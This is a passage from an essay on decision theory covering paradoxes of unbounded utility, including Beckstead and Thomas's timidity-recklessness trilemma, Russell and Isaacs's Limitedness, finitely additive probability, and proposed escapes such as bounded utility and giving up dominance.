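These contradictions all involve gambles with infinitely many outcomes, but a related one needs only two-outcome gambles. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so the person almost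 certainly dies that night.

Each exchange seems worth making, but the final ticket seems much worse than the original. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of the value of gambles must accept one of three consequences:

- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in a finite payoff, however large, can make up for a slight decrease in its probability.
- Recklessness: for any finite payoff and any positive probability, however small, that probability of some larger finite payoff is better than the first payoff for certain.
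- Non-transitivity: some A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A isn't better than C.

The definition of timidity covers every reasonable standard for a slight decrease. If a theory isn't timid, we can go from certainty to any positive probability in finitely many slight decreases, increasing the payoff each time by enough to make the new gamble better than the previous one. By transitivity, the last gamble is better than the original certain payoff, so the theory is reckless.

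An agent who maximises expected utility is reckless if their utility for finite payoffs has no upper limit, and timid if it has one. An axiom against either trait leaves the agents with the other, but adding both axioms to the VNM axioms leaves no agents, even if we consider only finite gambles.

Beckstead and Thomas also show that reckless agents have difficulty ranking infinite gambles. Suppose the prizes grow so quickly that a 1/2 chance of the first is better than $1 for certain, a 1/4 chance of the second is better than the first for certain, a 1/8 chance of the third is better than the second for certain, and so on. For an agent who values every dollar equally, the first three prizes could be $3, $13 and $105. Gamble A offers the first prize with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on.

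A is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of $13 with nothing otherwise, because it never pays less. So A is better than $3. Similarly, A is better than $13, because it is at least as good as a 1/8 chance of $105. By the same reasoning, A is better than every prize it could pay. Suppose we accept the principle that a gamble is better than a second gamble if it is better than every possible outcome of the second. Then A is better than itself.

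### Infinite values without endless growth

The two dominance principles in this argument compare gambles with outcomes, or compare two gambles state by state. Russell and Isaacs instead use Countable Independence, which also compares infinite mixtures of gambles, and they assume completeness throughout. In their version of the contradiction, a St. Petersburg ticket is a mixture of its outcomes and also a mixture of copies of itself. Each copy is better than the corresponding outcome, so Countable Independence makes the ticket better than itself.

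They derive a condition called Limitedness from Countable Independence. It rules out any infinite sequence of gambles that starts with one better than some fixed baseline and in which each later gamble is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to that baseline. One gamble is at least twice as good as another if an even chance of getting it or the baseline is at least as good as getting the other for certain.

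Some agents with infinite values satisfy this condition. Maggie, for instance, can stay at home, go to the park or go to the aquarium. She gives the aquarium absolute priority over the park, as the earlier agent gave survival priority over money, so she prefers any chance of the aquarium to the park for certain. But there is no endless growth, because a nonzero chance of the aquarium can double only finitely many times before it would exceed 1.

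Maggie's example also shows why the conflict needs a whole sequence of outcomes. She satisfies the earlier axiom of unbounded utility with the aquarium alone, because for every n she finds a 1/n chance of the aquarium, with home otherwise, at least as good as the park for certain. But she violates the VNM continuity axiom. So on the countable gambles, unbounded utility in this sense and outcome dominance exclude everyone only if we also require continuity.

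Giving up real-valued utility therefore allows infinite values but not endless growth in value. This holds even if each outcome in a sequence is infinitely better than the one before, because a gamble that gives every outcome some positive probability would again be better than all of them.

The following table compares the assumptions behind these contradictions.

| Argument | Completeness | Transitivity | How outcomes grow | What the dominance condition compares |
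|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with coin tosses (2022) | Not needed | Not needed | Gains, each more than twice as good as the last | Two infinite mixtures, with strict preference |
| g and h (2022) | Not needed | Needed | Gains, each at least twice as good as the last | Two infinite mixtures, with weak preference |
| Gains and losses (2022) | Not needed | Needed | Gains and losses, both without limit | An infinite mixture and one outcome |
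| Beckstead and Thomas | Not needed | Needed | Recklessness | A gamble and the outcomes of another, and two gambles state by state |
| Russell and Isaacs | Assumed | Assumed | Gambles, each at least twice as good as the last | Two infinite mixtures, with both weak and strict preference |

### Strong dominance and finitely additive probability

Agents with bounded utility avoid all the table's conflicts about infinite gambles, but they can face another conflict if their probabilities are only finitely additive, as Savage allowed. Strong dominance requires an agent to prefer one act to another if the first has a better outcome in every state.

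Let n be the earlier random whole number, which takes each of the values 0, 1, 2 and so on with probability 0. Suppose an agent can receive any sum from $0 to $1 and has utility u($x) = x. Act f pays 1/(n + 1) dollars, so it pays $1 if n is 0, 50 cents if n is 1, and so on. Act g always pays nothing.

Act f pays more than g in every state. But the number is above 99 with probability 1, so f pays less than a cent with probability 1. The same is true of any smaller positive amount, so f has expected utility 0, the same as g. The agent is therefore indifferent between f and g, which violates strong dominance.

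Adding strong dominance to Savage's seven axioms leaves no agent who faces a countable infinity of states and ranks infinitely many outcomes at different levels. P6 implies that each state has a probability of 0. Because utility is bounded, we can choose a sequence of outcomes whose utilities always rise or always fall towards a limit. One act yields the first outcome in the first state, the second in the second, and so on. Another yields the second outcome in the first state, the third in the second, and so on. Both acts have an expected utility equal to the limit, so the agent is indifferent between them. But one of them is better in every state, so this indifference violates strong dominance.

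The conflict disappears if the agent ranks only acts with finitely many outcomes. When one such act is better than another in every state, its advantage in utility has a positive minimum across states, and its expected utility is higher by at least that minimum.

If we also require countable additivity, P6 rules out a countable set of states, since at least one state would have positive probability. With uncountably many states, such as the points on a spinner's dial, countable additivity and strong dominance are compatible, but the agent may have to leave some acts unranked. Given the axiom of choice, no countably additive probability that stays the same when we rotate the dial can be defined for every set of points on it. Someone who wants probabilities for all events therefore has a reason to accept finite additivity and indifference between f and g.

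### Giving up unbounded utility

The 2022 work presents bounded utility as by far the easiest way out of the conflicts over infinite gambles, and Sniffnoy also favours it. Beckstead and Thomas find its consequences hard to accept when the payoffs are years of happy life or numbers of good lives.

They describe a choice that depends on a fair coin. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life already come very close to the upper limit of value. One option gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra years add almost no value, so the extra second of misery can outweigh them.

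In another example, n people will exist in a distant galaxy with probability p, whatever we do. We can either create n people here with a tiny probability q, in a case where the distant people don't exist, or create a trillion times as many here with probability p, in the case where they do. Even if p is more than a trillion times as large as q, a timid theory can deny that the second option is better. If n lives already come close enough to the upper limit, additional ones are worth very little. The value of creating lives here then depends on whether the distant people exist.

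Bounded utility doesn't rule out all long shots, either. In a world already close to the upper limit of value, a small benefit for everyone adds almost nothing. It can be better to benefit a few people only in the unlikely case that historians are wrong and the past was terrible, because the world would then be far below the limit.

We could instead keep unbounded utility and ignore probabilities below some threshold, but then, as Beckstead and Thomas note, creating one life with a probability just above the threshold is at least as good as creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuition against giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vastly greater one, taken in full generality, conflicts with three very plausible principles: that preferences don't form cycles, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that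 any outcome can be made better or worse.

### Giving up dominance or completeness

Some philosophers accept violations of dominance in infinite cases. Russell and Isaacs cite Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) as holding this view, and give an example of how someone who accepts such violations can lose money. Lin owns a St. Petersburg ticket, A. Someone in another city offers her $100 and a similar ticket, B, whose prize depends on a different coin, in exchange for A. The trip costs only $50, so Lin sets out. When she arrives, she learns that B has won $16. Since A is still worth more to her than any finite sum, she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer.

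Lin would have refused the exchange whatever B had won. Her preferences at each step led her to a plan that was certain to leave her worse off than if she had stayed at home. She could avoid this by predicting her refusal, but Russell and Isaacs describe a similar case in which a person who plans ahead pays $50 to avoid learning what her ticket has won. One defence is that each decision can be rational even if the sequence is not. Russell and Isaacs reply that this defence would equally undermine the corresponding argument for independence in finite cases, so it gives no reason to treat infinite gambles differently.

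Giving up completeness alone doesn't resolve the 2022 contradictions, because none of them depends on it. Giving it up can help if we also give up dominance for infinite mixtures. One proposal is to replace every utility above some number t with t and every utility below −t with −t, then compare the resulting averages as t grows. An agent who follows this rule finds p at least as good as q if p's average is at least as high as q's for every large enough t.

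If this agent has u($x) = x, they satisfy transitivity and independence, and they prefer a St. Petersburg ticket with an extra dollar to the same ticket without it. For the gamble k, the average keeps moving between about 33 and 67 cents as t grows. The agent therefore prefers k to $0 and $1 to k, although we can divide k into parts worth $0 each or into parts worth $1 each. They can't compare k with 50 cents.

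### Giving up some gambles, or the theory itself

Excluding gambles such as g and k from the domain also prevents the contradictions. We could go further and allow only finite gambles, on the grounds that nobody can consider infinitely many possibilities at once. The 2022 paper objects that if a person may face infinitely many different decisions in life, each with finitely many possible outcomes, then the parents' choice of how to raise that person was already a gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes.

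At the time, the author thought that someone committed to utility unbounded both above and below should instead stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty in decisions. They later became more sympathetic to violations of dominance, but never supplied the theory needed to replace probability.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) responds to Beckstead and Thomas by questioning whether we need a theory for such cases. It treats formal decision theory as a tool that breaks when values are huge and that people can sometimes set aside without being irrational. On this view, an agent can keep using expected utility for ordinary choices even if no agent satisfies all the axioms for extraordinary ones. But it is hard to decide when to stop using expected utility, because each of the devil's exchanges changes the probability by only 0.1% and none is an obvious place to stop.
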